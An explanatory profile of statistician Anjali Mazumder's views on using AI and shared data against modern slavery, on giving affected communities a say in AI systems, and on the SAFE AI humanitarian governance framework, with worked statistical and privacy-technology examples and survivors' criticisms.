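# Anjali Mazumder on deploying AI responsibly in the public interest

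## Anjali Mazumder's work and the public record of her views

Anjali Mazumder is a statistician at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national research centre for AI and data science, where she founded the AI and Human Rights theme. Her public position is that AI can help protect people whose rights are at risk, provided that the people a system affects share in decisions about it, that someone governs the data, and that someone is accountable for the results. She also holds that deciding not to use AI has to remain a real option.

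Mazumder's interviews are mostly about what data and AI can do. The conditions for using them responsibly come largely from documents she wrote with colleagues, so it is often hard to tell how much of the position is her own. This is true of all three areas covered here: modern slavery, the participation of affected people in AI projects, and humanitarian aid.

### Career and current roles

Mazumder holds a doctorate in statistics from Oxford and two master's degrees from Toronto, one in statistics and one in measurement and evaluation. According to an undated biography from the World Justice Project, an organisation that promotes the rule of law, she worked early in her career at the Medical Research Council, the University of Warwick and the Forensic Science Service in the UK, and at the Institute for Work & Health in Canada. In 2012 she joined the advisory committee of Canada's National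 DNA Databank.

When the World Justice Project published that biography, she was also an assistant research professor of statistics and data science at Carnegie Mellon University. The post is missing from her profile in the Royal Statistical Society's *RSS Council nominations for 2020 election* (2020) and from her 2026 biographies. It has probably ended, though no source gives an end date.

By September 2020 she was leading the Turing Institute's work on AI, justice and human rights. She also sat on a fingerprint interpretation subgroup of the UK's Forensic Science Regulator and on the board that manages the UK's Modern Slavery and Human Rights Policy and Evidence Centre. Neither of these two roles appears in her 2026 biographies, and it is unclear whether she still holds them.

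Mazumder is Director of Accountability, Inclusion and Rights at the Turing Institute, visiting faculty at Cambridge, and director of Artworthy Systems, according to *Dr Anjali Mazumder* by CDAC Network, an alliance of organisations working for trustworthy information in crises. The author notes in *SAFE AI* (McElhinney, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) list the same roles, so the information is current to at least May 2026.

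Both biographies describe her as an elected trustee of the Royal Statistical Society, which is out of date. She was elected to the society's Council, whose members are its trustees, and the society's *Council members elected for 2021* gives her term as four years from January 2021. The society's *Introducing our new officers and trustees for 2025* lists her among the members stepping down at the end of 2024, and the Charity Commission's *Trustees ROYAL STATISTICAL SOCIETY* does not list her.

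### Why a statistician starts with the data that are missing

The World Justice Project describes Mazumder's research as centring on probabilistic graphical models and latent variables. The most common kind of graphical model is a diagram in which each uncertain quantity is a node, and an arrow joins two nodes when one directly affects the other. A model of forced labour on building sites might have nodes for a confiscated passport, a debt to a recruiter, unpaid wages and a locked dormitory. Forced labour itself would be a latent variable, a quantity that the analyst cannot observe directly and has to infer from the others.

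The arrows keep the problem to a manageable size. The model assumes that each quantity depends directly only on its "parents", the nodes with arrows leading into it. The probability of a whole combination of facts is then a product of small terms:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

Without any such structure, a model of twenty yes-or-no quantities needs 1,048,575 separate probabilities, but it needs at most 160 if no node has more than three parents. When a new fact arrives, the analyst updates the other nodes using Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given evidence. A node without data stays in the model with its uncertainty intact. This suits work that has to combine police records, charity casework and survey answers, all of which are incomplete.

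Her work on statistics in law uses the same reasoning to measure how much a piece of evidence should change a court's view. The standard measure is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the prosecution's account is true, divided by its probability if the defence's account is true. Suppose that a trace always matches the person who left it and also matches one other person in every 1,000. The likelihood ratio is then 1,000. If any of 10,000 people could have left the trace, and nothing else points to the suspect, about ten innocent people would also match, so the probability that the suspect left it is only about 9 per cent. Anyone who uses software to flag possible traffickers or victims has the same problem, because the people sought are rare and even an accurate test will flag many others.

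Missing data cause a different kind of error. Suppose that two districts each have 1,000 people in forced labour, and that the authorities find 10 per cent of them in one district and 2 per cent in the other. The records will show 100 cases and 20 cases. A model that learns from those records will rate the first district as five times as dangerous, although both have the same number of victims. Collecting more records in the same way only makes the false ratio more precise. To correct it, the analyst needs independent knowledge of how victims come to official attention, which is not in the database but which survivors and frontline workers often have. Mazumder made a practical version of this point to DataIQ, a trade publication on data, when she described victim estimates that rest on scattered sources "with large gaps".

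Researchers can rarely run experiments on exploitation, because it would be unethical to assign people at random to a risk of it. They have to infer causes from whatever observations exist. The World Justice Project also lists this among Mazumder's interests, as causal inference "in the wild".

### Three areas of work

**Modern slavery** is an umbrella term for forced labour, human trafficking and similar exploitation that a person cannot refuse or leave. Khan (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence*, gave an estimate of 50 million people affected worldwide. Mazumder worked on the subject partly through Code 8.7, a network of computing and anti-slavery specialists that she co-organised. The network is named after the UN target on ending modern slavery and child labour, and held its first conference at UN headquarters in February 2019. In March 2020 it joined the Computing Community Consortium,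 a US research-planning body, for a workshop that brought together more than fifty computing researchers with anti-slavery practitioners and survivors. The US National Science Foundation funded the research agenda that followed, *CCC / Code 8.7 Applying AI in the Fight Against Modern Slavery* (Bliss, Briers and colleagues, 2021). Mazumder was on the seven-person steering committee, and Daniel Lopresti of Lehigh University was the lead organiser.

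The Turing Institute had its own funds for slavery research. An undated job notice, The Alan Turing Institute's *Research Assistant, Data Sharing for Human Rights Applications*, lists three internal programmes as sources: AI for Science and Government, Defence and Security, and Finance. Some of the money therefore came through a defence programme, which is relevant to who might want the resulting tools.

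**Participatory AI** is AI work in which the people a system affects take part in decisions about it. Mazumder has written on it with Yesim Kakalic of the Turing Institute and Jatinder Singh, who holds posts at the institute and at Cambridge. In their conference poster, *TAIME Framework with MUVGs*, they argue that marginalised, under-represented and vulnerable groups must have a part in developing new AI tools, and that many attempts to include them fall short. In December 2024, researchers working with FilmAid Kenya held focus groups with 193 people in Kenya's Kakuma refugee camp and the neighbouring Kalobeyei settlement. McElhinney and colleagues count those sessions as part of the groundwork for SAFE AI, a project funded by the UK government.

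**Humanitarian action** means efforts to save lives, relieve suffering and protect people's dignity in wars, disasters and other crises. Humanitarian organisations commit to the principles of humanity, impartiality, neutrality and independence. Some already use AI to assess needs or to decide who should receive cash. SAFE AI, the Standards and Assurance Framework for Ethical AI, is a governance framework for organisations that do this or are considering it. CDAC Network and the Turing Institute built it with Humanitarian AI Advisory, a consultancy founded by Michael Tjalve. The UK Foreign, Commonwealth & Development Office (FCDO) funded it.

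CDAC Network announced the project in March 2025, while aid budgets were falling. At a roundtable that month, summarised in ReliefWeb's *FCDO SAFE AI Roundtable* (2025), the FCDO's humanitarian director Matthew Wyatt said that 300 million people needed lifesaving support and that the system would meet the needs of only 100 million. The fear behind SAFE AI is that agencies under such pressure will adopt AI to save money before they have worked out how to control it. *The governance gap in humanitarian AI* (McElhinney, Mazumder and Tjalve, 2026), a briefing from March 2026, argued for a shared standard. Version 1.1 of the framework followed in May 2026, and according to CDAC Network's *SAFE AI*, version 1.2 replaced it in August. Helen McElhinney, Mazumder, Tjalve, Suzy Madigan and Sarah Spencer wrote both versions, and CDAC Network calls all of them except Madigan "founding architects".

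"Assurance" in the title means checking a system against an outside standard, with evidence that an independent party can inspect. In aviation, for example, a manufacturer does not certify its own aircraft. McElhinney and colleagues call version 1.1 of SAFE AI a foundation for assurance, "not assurance itself", because the independent auditors it would need do not exist yet. The framework is voluntary and confers no certificate.

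The authors also have close ties to their funder, the FCDO. Two FCDO directors wrote the foreword to version 1.1, and Spencer is now deputy head of the department's international technology department. The document carries the usual notice that its views are not necessarily government policy, but the foreword's praise is still a sponsor's endorsement and is little evidence that the framework works.

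### What the record contains

There are few statements in Mazumder's own words. The longest is the interview with DataIQ, on data about slavery. *How AI is helping uncover modern slavery*, a report on a webinar by the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, quotes her directly once, on how traffickers move money through banks. Neither page is dated, but both are probably several years old, because they put the number of people in slavery at about 40 million, whereas Khan gave 50 million in 2023, and they describe the UN's 2025 deadline as still ahead. In them she discusses satellite imagery, network analysis and the detection of unusual transactions, so her comments may not reflect her views on current language models.

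More recently, Mazumder was one of five panellists in a 2025 discussion at a humanitarian conference, available on CDAC Network's podcast *Information is aid*. She is not known to have given evidence to a parliamentary committee, and neither the interview nor the webinar report touches on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) or catastrophic risk.

Readers can easily credit Mazumder with other people's remarks. In the webinar report, Nadya Bliss of Arizona State University makes the comment that "lived experience" is vital, although it would fit Mazumder's later work well. CDAC Network's launch announcement for SAFE AI quotes McElhinney, Tjalve and an FCDO official, but not Mazumder. ReliefWeb's summary of the roundtable lists nearly twenty points without attributing any of them.

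The co-authored documents are longer, more recent and more explicit about policy, but they are weaker evidence of what she herself thinks. The recommended citation for the governance gap briefing reads "McElhinney, H. with Mazumder, A. & Tjalve, M.", which suggests that McElhinney was the main author. The framework has five authors, who disclose that they used AI tools for research synthesis, structural analysis and help with drafting, and say that the substantive ideas and final judgement were their own. Readers can therefore fairly attribute the framework's positions to Mazumder, but they can't be sure that any particular phrase is hers.

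The Code 8.7 report is an even less certain guide to Mazumder's views, because it came out of a large workshop and much of it consists of imagined future scenarios. In one of them, a global observatory searches social media photographs and video from public spaces for signs of trafficking. Mazumder's membership of the steering committee is weak evidence that she would want such an observatory built.

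A view can count as Mazumder's alone only if a source quotes her or reports her remarks by name. Positions in a document with several named authors belong to them jointly. If she was only a member of a project or its committee, the position is the project's and may not be hers.

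## Using AI and shared data against modern slavery

Mazumder argues for using AI against modern slavery because information about it is scattered. In Bates Wells' *The Modern Slavery Act* (2020), an interview in a law firm's newsletter, she said that organisations collect data on slavery in different ways and often cannot use each other's records or find out who holds what. She called sharing data between sectors "a priority and a real challenge" and linked poor evidence gathering to the small number of prosecutions in the UK. She said people often asked her whether AI was the silver bullet, and that she did not think there was one.

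She had made the same point a year earlier, at the first Code 8.7 conference. Landman, Trodd and colleagues (2019), in *Code 8.7*, report five uses that she saw for AI: measuring how common slavery is and who is vulnerable to it, understanding the routes into exploitation to prevent it, finding perpetrators and victims, building tools reliable enough for a court to admit, and directing resources to victims and those who help them. The same chapter, written by Nadya Bliss, includes a warning that developers have to allow for algorithmic bias and the law, and need colleagues who are not technologists, but it is unclear whether the warning was Mazumder's or Bliss's.

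### What the methods can find

Mazumder told DataIQ that her group models "pathways of exploitation" to find points where someone could step in. An analyst lists the stages, such as a job offer, a debt to a recruiter, a journey and a confiscated passport, and estimates how often people pass from one stage to another. The analyst can then change one stage in the model and see how many fewer people reach the end.

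Suppose that 1,000 people take jobs abroad and 400 of them borrow money to pay a recruiter. If 25 per cent of the borrowers and 5 per cent of the others end up in forced labour, that makes 100 and 30 people, or 130 in all. A limit on recruitment fees that halved the number of borrowers would reduce the total to 90, but only if the debt itself causes the harm. If borrowers are at greater risk simply because they are poorer, the limit would change much less. The model therefore needs evidence about causes, not just a record of who borrowed and who was exploited.

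Satellite images can help where nobody keeps records. Mazumder's example was another group's project, Slavery from Space, in which the University of Nottingham's Rights Lab looks for brick kilns in rural India. In projects of this kind, people usually mark the kilns in a sample of images, train a program to recognise the shape, and run it on images of a much larger area. Mazumder described a kiln as a possible sign of a risk of bonded labour, in which a person works to pay off a debt and cannot leave. Someone still has to visit, because the images don't show the terms on which people work there. According to Landman and colleagues, the method estimates the number of sites where slavery is likely and does not measure slavery itself.

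In the AI for Good webinar, which United Nations University's *History of Code 8.7* dates to 24 February 2021, Mazumder described her own team's work on financial flows. According to ITU, the team uses anomaly detection and network analysis. Anomaly detection software learns what is normal for a certain kind of customer, such as how often they deposit cash and whom they pay, and scores new activity by how far it departs from that. Network analysis maps accounts as points and payments as lines, and the analyst looks for patterns that honest business rarely produces. For example, the wages of fifteen workers might go into accounts that all share a phone number, then be transferred to a single person the same day.

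The Fuller Project's *AI is transforming the fight against trafficking* describes how software at the bank Santander flagged a 34-year-old man who made regular payments to budget airlines, mobile phone providers and two classified-advertising sites. None of the payments stood out on its own. The bank reported the case to the National Crime Agency, and it led to a trafficking network. Around 17 people at Santander review such alerts, because the software can only detect that something is unusual.

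Mazumder told The Fuller Project that the technology is best treated as an indicator of possible risk, which someone then has to investigate, probably offline and in person. She also said the tools can cause harm as well as detect it. The article is undated, but it describes workshops she ran around 2017 as nearly a decade ago, so these are probably among her latest remarks on the subject.

Follow-up is essential because sex workers who have not been trafficked also advertise online and deposit cash at times that banks treat as suspicious. Olivia Snow, a dominatrix and researcher at UCLA, said sex workers had reported frozen accounts for decades. She suspects her work is why she cannot send money from her own account, but expects never to know for sure. A review inside the bank does little to help someone in that position, because the reviewers see the same transactions as the software and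 the customer has no chance to explain them.

### Counting people who are missing from the records

DataIQ's account of the interview ends with a caution that when satellite, mobile phone and transaction data are merged, some people may be missed and others counted twice. The caution is apparently Mazumder's, although it is not in quotation marks.

Suppose the police have a list of 100 victims, a charity has a list of 80, and 20 people are on both. Adding the lists gives 180, but only 160 different people are on them. Finding the 20 can be difficult because a victim may give the police and the charity different names, and either organisation may remove names before sharing its data.

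The overlap also gives a rough idea of how many people are on neither list. The police list contains 20 of the charity's 80 people, which is a quarter. If it also contains a quarter of all victims, there are 400 victims, and 240 of them are on neither list. Statisticians call this method capture–recapture. It assumes that being on one list does not affect a person's chance of being on the other. If the police refer victims to the charity, the overlap is larger than chance would make it and the estimate is too low. If an analyst recognises only 10 of the 20 shared people, the estimate is too high, at 800 victims instead of 400. Some victims, such as workers kept at sea or in private homes, may have almost no chance of appearing on either list, and the estimate leaves them out.

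Andrew Wallis, chief executive of the anti-slavery charity Unseen, told Bates Wells in the same joint interview that the UK government put the number of victims at 10,000 to 13,000 at any one time, but that experts thought the true number could be ten times as high.

In the DataIQ interview, Mazumder reportedly said that 9,000 people a day would have to leave slavery to meet the UN goal of ending it by 2025. That figure is too low for that deadline. Even if nobody new entered slavery, freeing 40 million people between the start of 2019 and the end of 2025 would have required more than 15,000 a day. At 9,000 a day it would take about 12 years, which fits 2030, the general deadline for the UN's development goals, much better. United Nations University's *AI for Good Global Summit* quotes the full target, which applies the 2025 date only to ending child labour and requires states to take "immediate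 and effective measures" against forced labour, modern slavery and trafficking.

The current estimate, in Walk Free's *Global findings*, is that 49.6 million people were in modern slavery on any given day in 2021. Reducing that number to zero at a rate of 9,000 people a day would take about 15 years.

### Sharing a result without sharing the records

To merge lists, organisations have to show each other their records, which they are often not allowed to do. *Privacy Technologies for Financial Intelligence* (Li, Ranbaduge and Ng, 2024) describes the same problem in financial crime generally, where evidence is scattered across banks, regulators and police forces, and privacy constraints keep them from combining it.

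Mazumder proposes using privacy-enhancing technologies, which let organisations learn from data together without showing each other the underlying records. ITU mentions one of them, secure multi-party computation, directly after her remark that police officers often struggle to communicate with financial institutions. She led a project on these technologies with Mark Briers of the Turing Institute. Purely legal arrangements for sharing data had not succeeded, and the team wanted to see what technical methods could add, according to *Enabling trust, security and privacy in addressing modern slavery*, a project page from Modern Slavery PEC, the research centre on whose board she sat.

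The simplest form of multi-party computation adds up secret numbers. Suppose three banks want to know how many trafficking alerts they have raised in total in one town. Bank A has 4, Bank B has 7 and Bank C has 2, and none wants to reveal its own number. They agree to count on a clock with 100 hours, so that 99 is followed by 0 and 104 counts as 4. Each bank then splits its number into three random shares that add up to it on that clock, keeps one share and sends one to each of the other banks.

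| | Share for A | Share for B | Share for C | Adds up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank A's number | 31 | 58 | 15 | 104, counts as 4 |
| Bank B's number | 62 | 9 | 36 | 107, counts as 7 |
| Bank C's number | 85 | 44 | 73 | 202, counts as 2 |
| Sum of the shares each bank holds | 178, counts as 78 | 111, counts as 11 | 124, counts as 24 | 113, counts as 13 |

Each bank adds up the three shares it holds and announces only that sum. The announced sums are 78, 11 and 24, which make 113, or 13 on the clock, the correct total. Bank A has seen one share of Bank B's number, the 62, but depending on the other two shares, B's number could be anything from 0 to 99, so A learns nothing about it from the 62.

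The total still reveals some information. Bank A has 4 alerts, so it can work out that the other two have 9 between them, and if A and B share their counts, they can work out that C has 2. The protection improves with more participants. The 13 alerts also may not mean 13 people, because one customer could have triggered alerts at two banks. To remove the duplicates, the banks would need a more elaborate protocol that matches customers without revealing who they are. Li and colleagues count privacy-preserving matching among the recent advances in the field.

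Multi-party computation hides the inputs but does not check them. If Bank B's software mistakes sex workers for trafficking victims, its input of 7 is wrong, and the secrecy makes the error harder for the other banks to notice. The method also does not control how anyone uses a correct answer, or ensure that the people in the records agreed to this use of their data.

All three problems appear in research that Mazumder co-wrote. For *The tensions of data sharing for human rights* (2024), Hancock, Mahesh and colleagues interviewed 37 people from UK charities, police forces, government, business and research, and held three workshops. One workshop participant thought that Romanian victims might be over-represented in the data because the authorities had put special effort into tracking Romanian cases. Several interviewees worried that others would reuse data for new purposes without the victim's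 knowledge. The authors thought it would be very hard for victims to withdraw consent, because victims could not tell where their data had gone.

The clearest harm came from lawful data sharing. In 2018 two charities complained that police were passing the details of slavery victims and witnesses to the Home Office for immigration enforcement. The police inspectorate found supporting evidence, and warned that abusers were using the threat of police involvement to control their victims. It called for a "firewall" between the slavery and immigration systems, which the Home Office declined to build. Better encryption would not have protected these victims, because the Home Office could lawfully receive the data.

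The paper seems to have grown out of the project that Mazumder led with Briers, since it had the same funder and its acknowledgements include several of the same partners. The project aimed to "enable data flows", but Hancock and colleagues concluded that data flows can hurt the people they are meant to help. They still wanted organisations to weigh that risk against the risk of not sharing. The paper is the best evidence that Mazumder takes the dangers seriously, although its conclusions belong to all five authors. They interviewed no victims, and their sample does not represent the whole field.

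### What Code 8.7 recommended

The two Code 8.7 meetings had already dealt with some of these problems. The 2019 conference had more than 30 speakers and 120 participants, from AI research, charities, companies, government and policing. Four survivors attended on scholarships, including Sharlena Powell, who wrote a chapter of Landman and colleagues' report. Powell found the event inclusive and liked that it opened with a survivor perspective, which organisers usually leave until the end. She objected to a comment that survivors rarely talk about the future, calling it disempowering. She also wanted survivors to write a common glossary for the field, with input from researchers.

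The report recommends common data standards so that organisations use terms in the same way. It also says they should have a clear purpose for all the data they collect, avoid collecting information that identifies people wherever possible, and give survivors input into how they collect and use data. Another proposal was for data trusts, whose members agree in advance on shared ethics, a common portal and rules for handling the data they exchange.

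The conference's nine-member organising committee, which included Mazumder, wrote the closing chapter. The committee acknowledged that survivors and frontline charities did not trust others not to sell or mishandle their data. It also listed four possible projects, including a "Global Slavery Observatory" that would map slavery in near real time. The chapter ties Mazumder to the observatory idea more closely than her role in the later workshop does. However, the 2019 version would have combined existing databases and satellite projects, and the committee did not mention video from public spaces.

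The 2020 workshop was more academic. Its participant list includes two people from the Survivor Alliance and staff from the International Labour Organization, the US labour department and the credit agency Experian. In the resulting 2021 report, Bliss and colleagues recommended that design projects hire survivors as paid developers and participants. They also proposed paying survivors around the world who chose to describe how traffickers had recruited and exploited them.

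Most of the report's privacy measures appear in imagined scenarios, where organisations tell people how they are using their data, people can withdraw at any time, and auditors check what each organisation keeps and discards. The scenarios describe a good future system but do not commit anyone to building it. The report openly acknowledges that projects against trafficking often lack baseline figures and control groups, and that it may be impossible to tell whether a project has stopped the crime or only moved it. A tool could therefore harm people's privacy without anyone being able to show that it works.

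### Objections from survivors and researchers

Sabra Boyd, a writer and trafficking survivor, disputes the idea that more data makes people safer. Her June 2023 openDemocracy article, *How big tech and AI are putting trafficking survivors at risk*, describes a summit that Amazon hosted in Seattle in September 2022. Only two of the listed speakers were survivors. Boyd argues that privacy and safety are the same thing for someone whose trafficker is still looking for them. One of the survivors said that data given to the police had made their own relatives more vulnerable to traffickers. Boyd also thinks that companies use the poor quality of trafficking data as a reason to collect more of it. The summit was named after Tech Against Trafficking, a business initiative that had helped organise the 2019 Code 8.7 conference, so her criticism concerns organisations close to Mazumder's own network.

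Mazumder's safeguards answer part of this objection. Multi-party computation reduces the number of organisations that hold a survivor's file, and the conference's rule that data collection must have a clear purpose would rule out gathering everything in case it proves useful. Boyd's distrust of the police is harder to answer. She knows survivors whose traffickers were police officers or had police protection. Finding perpetrators is one of Mazumder's five uses for AI, and the results would normally go to the police. These survivors need an enforceable limit on who receives the results, like the firewall the Home Office refused.

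Privacy technology also doesn't address the objection that these tools are biased. Kjellgren argues in *Good Tech, Bad Tech* that big-data research on sex trafficking reinforces stereotypes of it. For example, the Fuller Project describes a 2016 model trained on sex advertisements that learned to treat the word "Asian" as a sign of trafficking. Mazumder told the outlet that gaps and bias in the data need attention, and that there must be mechanisms to keep vulnerable groups from being targeted, but she did not specify any. Musto, Thakor and Gerasimov go further and argue that trafficking calls for political will, not technological fixes. Mazumder partly concedes this by rejecting the idea of a silver bullet, though she plainly thinks the tools are worth having.

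For *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026) interviewed 14 people who build, study or govern anti-trafficking AI in policing, business, research and survivor support. The interviewees were all committed to fighting exploitation but disagreed about what that required of them. One worked on a chatbot for people who might be in exploitation, and assumed that an abuser could be looking over the user's shoulder. The chatbot therefore has no user accounts, does not collect IP addresses and has a quick-exit button. Another, who gathers intelligence from the dark web, said that where there is exploitation people "have no right to privacy". A third, who also worked with law enforcement, thought that identifying individuals made a system much riskier, and accepted that avoiding it would weaken investigations.

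All three could probably agree with Mazumder that data sharing should respect "legal, ethical and social considerations", as she put it to Bates Wells. But they would build very different systems, because the phrase leaves open what to do when protecting one person's privacy means failing to find another who needs help.

Do-Ngoc and Carmel also traced how ethical concerns drop out of a project. Some people never notice them. One investigator, asked whether demographic indicators could lead to racial profiling, had nothing to add. Others see the concerns but put detection or revenue first, or lack the time and authority to act. One developer held that ethics was the responsibility of whoever applied the technology. Even a tool that addresses a concern may lapse when its staff leave. Do-Ngoc and Carmel recommend lasting, funded ways for affected people's knowledge to change a design, and written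 records of each trade-off, including what the designers chose not to collect. Consultation that doesn't change decisions would be "participation washing". Their evidence is limited to what 14 people said about their own work, and like Hancock and colleagues they interviewed no survivors.

Boyd proposes a more radical remedy, in which technology companies hire survivors as project managers and let them veto dangerous ideas. The paid roles that Bliss and colleagues recommended would partly meet this demand, as would the right to withdraw one's data. But a project can continue without one person's record, and neither the Code 8.7 reports nor Mazumder's remarks propose giving survivors the power to stop it.

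## Giving affected people a say in AI systems

The Code 8.7 reports proposed paying survivors for their advice but did not propose letting them stop a project. In later work, Mazumder and her co-authors argue that the people an AI system affects should share in decisions about it and, in high-risk cases, be able to halt it. This argument appears in a study she wrote with Kakalic and Singh and in the SAFE AI framework, which she wrote with four others.

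### The TAIME study

TAIME stands for "Transforming AI with Meaningful Engagement". Kakalic and colleagues first reviewed the literature and found little on participatory AI with marginalised, under-represented or vulnerable groups. They then interviewed 24 of the 70 people they had invited. The poster describes the participants as AI developers and experts in participatory AI, from universities and the private sector.

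The team analysed the interviews by a standard method, attaching a short label, or code, to each passage of interest and then merging overlapping codes into broader themes. One of the codes was "intention vs. structural systems". The team reduced 693 codes to 73 over several rounds, then combined the results with the literature review to make a framework for running participatory projects. The number of codes doesn't measure how many interviewees held a given view.

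The poster lists three main barriers: participation-washing, or consultation that leaves the design unchanged; the digital divide, meaning that some people lack the technology or the skills to use it; and unequal power between developers and participants. The remedies include being open about the project, respecting local culture, running tailored digital literacy programmes and decentralising decisions. Above all, participants "must be decision-makers". Only this remedy directly addresses participation-washing, because a team can win people's trust and train them well but still ignore what they say.

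Professionals are a good source on why participation fails inside a project, but a weak one on what excluded people want. Some of those people might prefer a fast complaints process to months of workshops. The study also can't show that participation improves AI, because the researchers assumed from the start that it was needed. The poster is undated and does not explain how developers and participants should divide decisions. SAFE AI, which lists Singh among its expert contributors, is more specific on this.

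### What refugees said in Kakuma

The SAFE AI project consulted people who depend on aid through focus groups with 193 people in Kakuma and Kalobeyei, which local facilitators were trained to help run. McElhinney and colleagues cite the resulting paper as Suge et al. (2026), and its lead author is presumably Stella Suge of FilmAid Kenya. CDAC Network credits the paper to "CDAC Network and colleagues", which leaves open whether Mazumder is one of them, so this report attributes the findings only to the project.

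One participant said that refugees needed to be involved in decisions "because we refugees are the ones affected". The researchers also found that organisations had sometimes ignored what people told them in earlier consultations, which gave residents little reason to expect better this time. According to McElhinney and colleagues, the risk of participation-washing came from the unequal power between aid providers and recipients, and between technical experts and people with lived experience, rather than from a lack of awareness of AI. This is a reason to doubt how much TAIME's literacy programmes could achieve alone, because training can help people understand a system but does not make an agency act on their opinion of it.

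The focus groups relied on trust that FilmAid Kenya had already built over years of work in the camp. An agency with a new tool and no local history could not expect people to speak as openly.

CDAC Network's *Addressing power dynamics in participatory AI for crisis-affected communities* calls the pilot the earliest documented attempt to involve refugees in designing and governing AI. The pilot provides good evidence of how residents had experienced consultation. But nobody deployed an AI system during it, so it cannot show whether giving residents more power would have produced a better system.

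### From consultation to a power to stop

McElhinney and colleagues distinguish co-design from user-centred design. In user-centred design, designers consult users but make the final decisions and do not commit to acting on what they hear. In co-design, affected people are partners with defined influence over decisions, from choosing the problem to evaluating the finished system.

Suppose an agency plans a chatbot to answer questions about food distribution, and residents say they would rather ask a person. A user-centred team might make the chatbot friendlier. In co-design, the residents could press the agency to drop the chatbot and put more staff at the distribution point. According to the framework, co-design of this kind is rare in humanitarian work.

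"Community in the loop" is a rule for giving affected people a say in AI systems. The phrase adapts "human in the loop", the idea that a person should supervise or take part in an AI system's decisions. CDAC Network's *Community-in-the-loop* points out that this person could simply be a technical adviser at headquarters.

McElhinney, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) set out detailed demands in a companion document, in *SAFE AI Tools and Guidance*. They want agencies to start talking to a community before proposing AI, so that people can say AI is the wrong answer. They regard co-design that relies on unpaid labour as another form of participation-washing, so they want agencies to pay participants for their time and expertise. Agencies should also announce which decisions are open to the community and which are not. Starting early matters because people tend to find participation tokenistic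 if it begins after others have fixed the aims and the data, according to *The urban right to AI* (2026), a work on AI in public space.

During design, the agency and the community agree on red lines, such as never contacting children and never processing information that identifies individuals. During testing, speakers of the local languages look for errors that a supplier's own tests may miss, such as a dropped negative. If the message "you do not need to register again" lost its "not", thousands of people could queue for nothing. After launch, the community can trigger a review and require the agency to pause or stop the system. If the agency retires the system, it should tell people why, what will happen to their data and how they will continue to receive help.

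The power to stop a system amounts to a veto, but its strength is unclear. McElhinney and colleagues refer to "rights to consultation and veto", and under their guidance high-risk uses are conditional on the authority to require a pause or stop. Under the same guidance, the organisation should define how much control communities have, and it can keep some decisions for itself if it says so and gives reasons.

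Enforcement is the weakest part because the framework is voluntary and does not yet have independent auditors to check whether an agency has honoured a veto. A community would have a written record of the agency's promises to support a complaint, but the agency could still refuse. These details come from version 1.1. In their summary of version 1.2, McElhinney and colleagues still make community co-design mandatory for high-risk uses.

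A written record can also hide participation-washing, since an agency can document a workshop thoroughly and change nothing. Sarah Spencer, one of the SAFE AI authors, raised the problem at the Foreign Office roundtable in March 2025 and asked what good participation looks like. Tim Davies of Connected by Data, an organisation that campaigns for communities to have a say over data, answered that it should be informed, have an impact and leave democratic life stronger. In *SAFE AI Roundtable*, Davies suggests asking the people who were supposed to benefit what changed. If they can't say, the participation may not have been meaningful. Neither Davies's notes nor ReliefWeb's summary of the event attributes any remark to Mazumder.

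### Two different reasons for involving people

One argument for community in the loop is that people who live with a system notice failures that internal tests miss. Suppose an agency's register has 1,000 entries, and 60 of them each cover two families who share a card. A program that allots one ration per entry will match the register, but those 120 families will have only 60 rations between them. Checking the program against the register can't reveal the mistake because the register contains it too, but the families' neighbours could quickly point it out.

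The other argument is about rights. In *SAFE AI Framework*, McElhinney, Mazumder and colleagues argue that people should know when automation is in use and how it reaches decisions, and be able to contest those decisions. They include people who never use the system themselves, such as a refugee whose data passes through several agencies. The argument would apply even if the system made no errors, because it concerns how an organisation may exercise power over people who depend on it.

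The arguments usually favour the same safeguards, but they lead to different conclusions when a system works well and people reject it. Suppose iris scans at a food distribution point turn away fewer eligible people than paper cards did, but residents find it degrading to be scanned for food. The agency can listen to the objection and keep scanning if the only purpose of participation is to catch errors, but it has to stop if the community has authority over the system.

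The rights to know, understand and contest do not quite justify that veto. A resident could know about the scanner, understand it and have a wrong decision corrected while the agency kept using it against the wishes of the whole camp. Justifying a veto also requires the claim that a community is entitled to decide collectively how others may use technology on it. McElhinney and colleagues evidently believe this, since they write of giving communities "authority over a system that affects their lives". They describe the ability to see, understand and contest a system as the minimum and co-design as good practice, but they offer little argument for going from one to the other.

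The opposite case is a popular system that works badly, such as a chatbot that people like for its quick, friendly answers but which often gives the wrong clinic hours. The guidance covers both cases by assuming that either the community or the agency may abandon a system, so the system runs only while both accept it. The drawback is that people who would have benefited may lose the system because others objected.

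### Who speaks for a community

In a large camp, only a few residents can attend workshops, and those who do may be the best connected. McElhinney and colleagues tell agencies to identify marginalised people at the start, consult them safely and in several ways, and keep checking who is missing. They also warn that the people who help design a system may differ from those it affects, and ask teams to work out how to represent those affected.

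None of this settles disagreements within a community. If long-standing residents approve a ranking that puts new arrivals last, their power to veto it doesn't protect the new arrivals. The agency would have to stop the system itself, on the grounds that aid should go to those in greatest need.

The guidance also acknowledges that participants may face threats, surveillance or reprisals for speaking up, and suggests protecting them through pseudonymous feedback or trusted intermediaries. However, these measures make it harder to check whose views the agency has heard.

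Davies argues that when resources are short, having a few people with relevant experience and proper support in the meetings where decisions are made may achieve more than a large consultation. He also suggests that people who have lived through a crisis and are now in a more stable situation could speak for those still in one. Both ideas would make participation more practical, but they also make it matter more who is chosen.

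### Cost and speed in an emergency

The roundtable heard that participatory AI takes time and money, and that humanitarian AI gets too little of either, according to ReliefWeb. In *Participatory AI & Social Justice*, Lupetti, Harrington and colleagues (2026) write that such work demands a lot of time, money and emotional labour from both participants and researchers, and ask how it can continue when a project's funding ends.

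*SAFE AI* replies that agencies should use the complaints and feedback channels they already have, and that participation prevents expensive mistakes. *Participatory AI* (2025), on the Scandinavian tradition of designing technology with its users, supports the second point with case studies. In one project, Wikinsert, discussions with participants led the team to reject automation, which saved it from building features that nobody wanted. Such case studies can't show what the projects would have cost without participation, but early objections are plausibly cheaper to deal with than late ones.

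Sudden emergencies make it harder to give affected people a say. McElhinney and colleagues say the framework is best suited to crises where aid operations are already running, and can help agencies plan for future ones. But their guidance is that a high-risk system should not go ahead until the community has real influence over it. Taken literally, this would prevent an agency with no local relationships from using AI to decide which villages to help first after an earthquake, however much time it saved.

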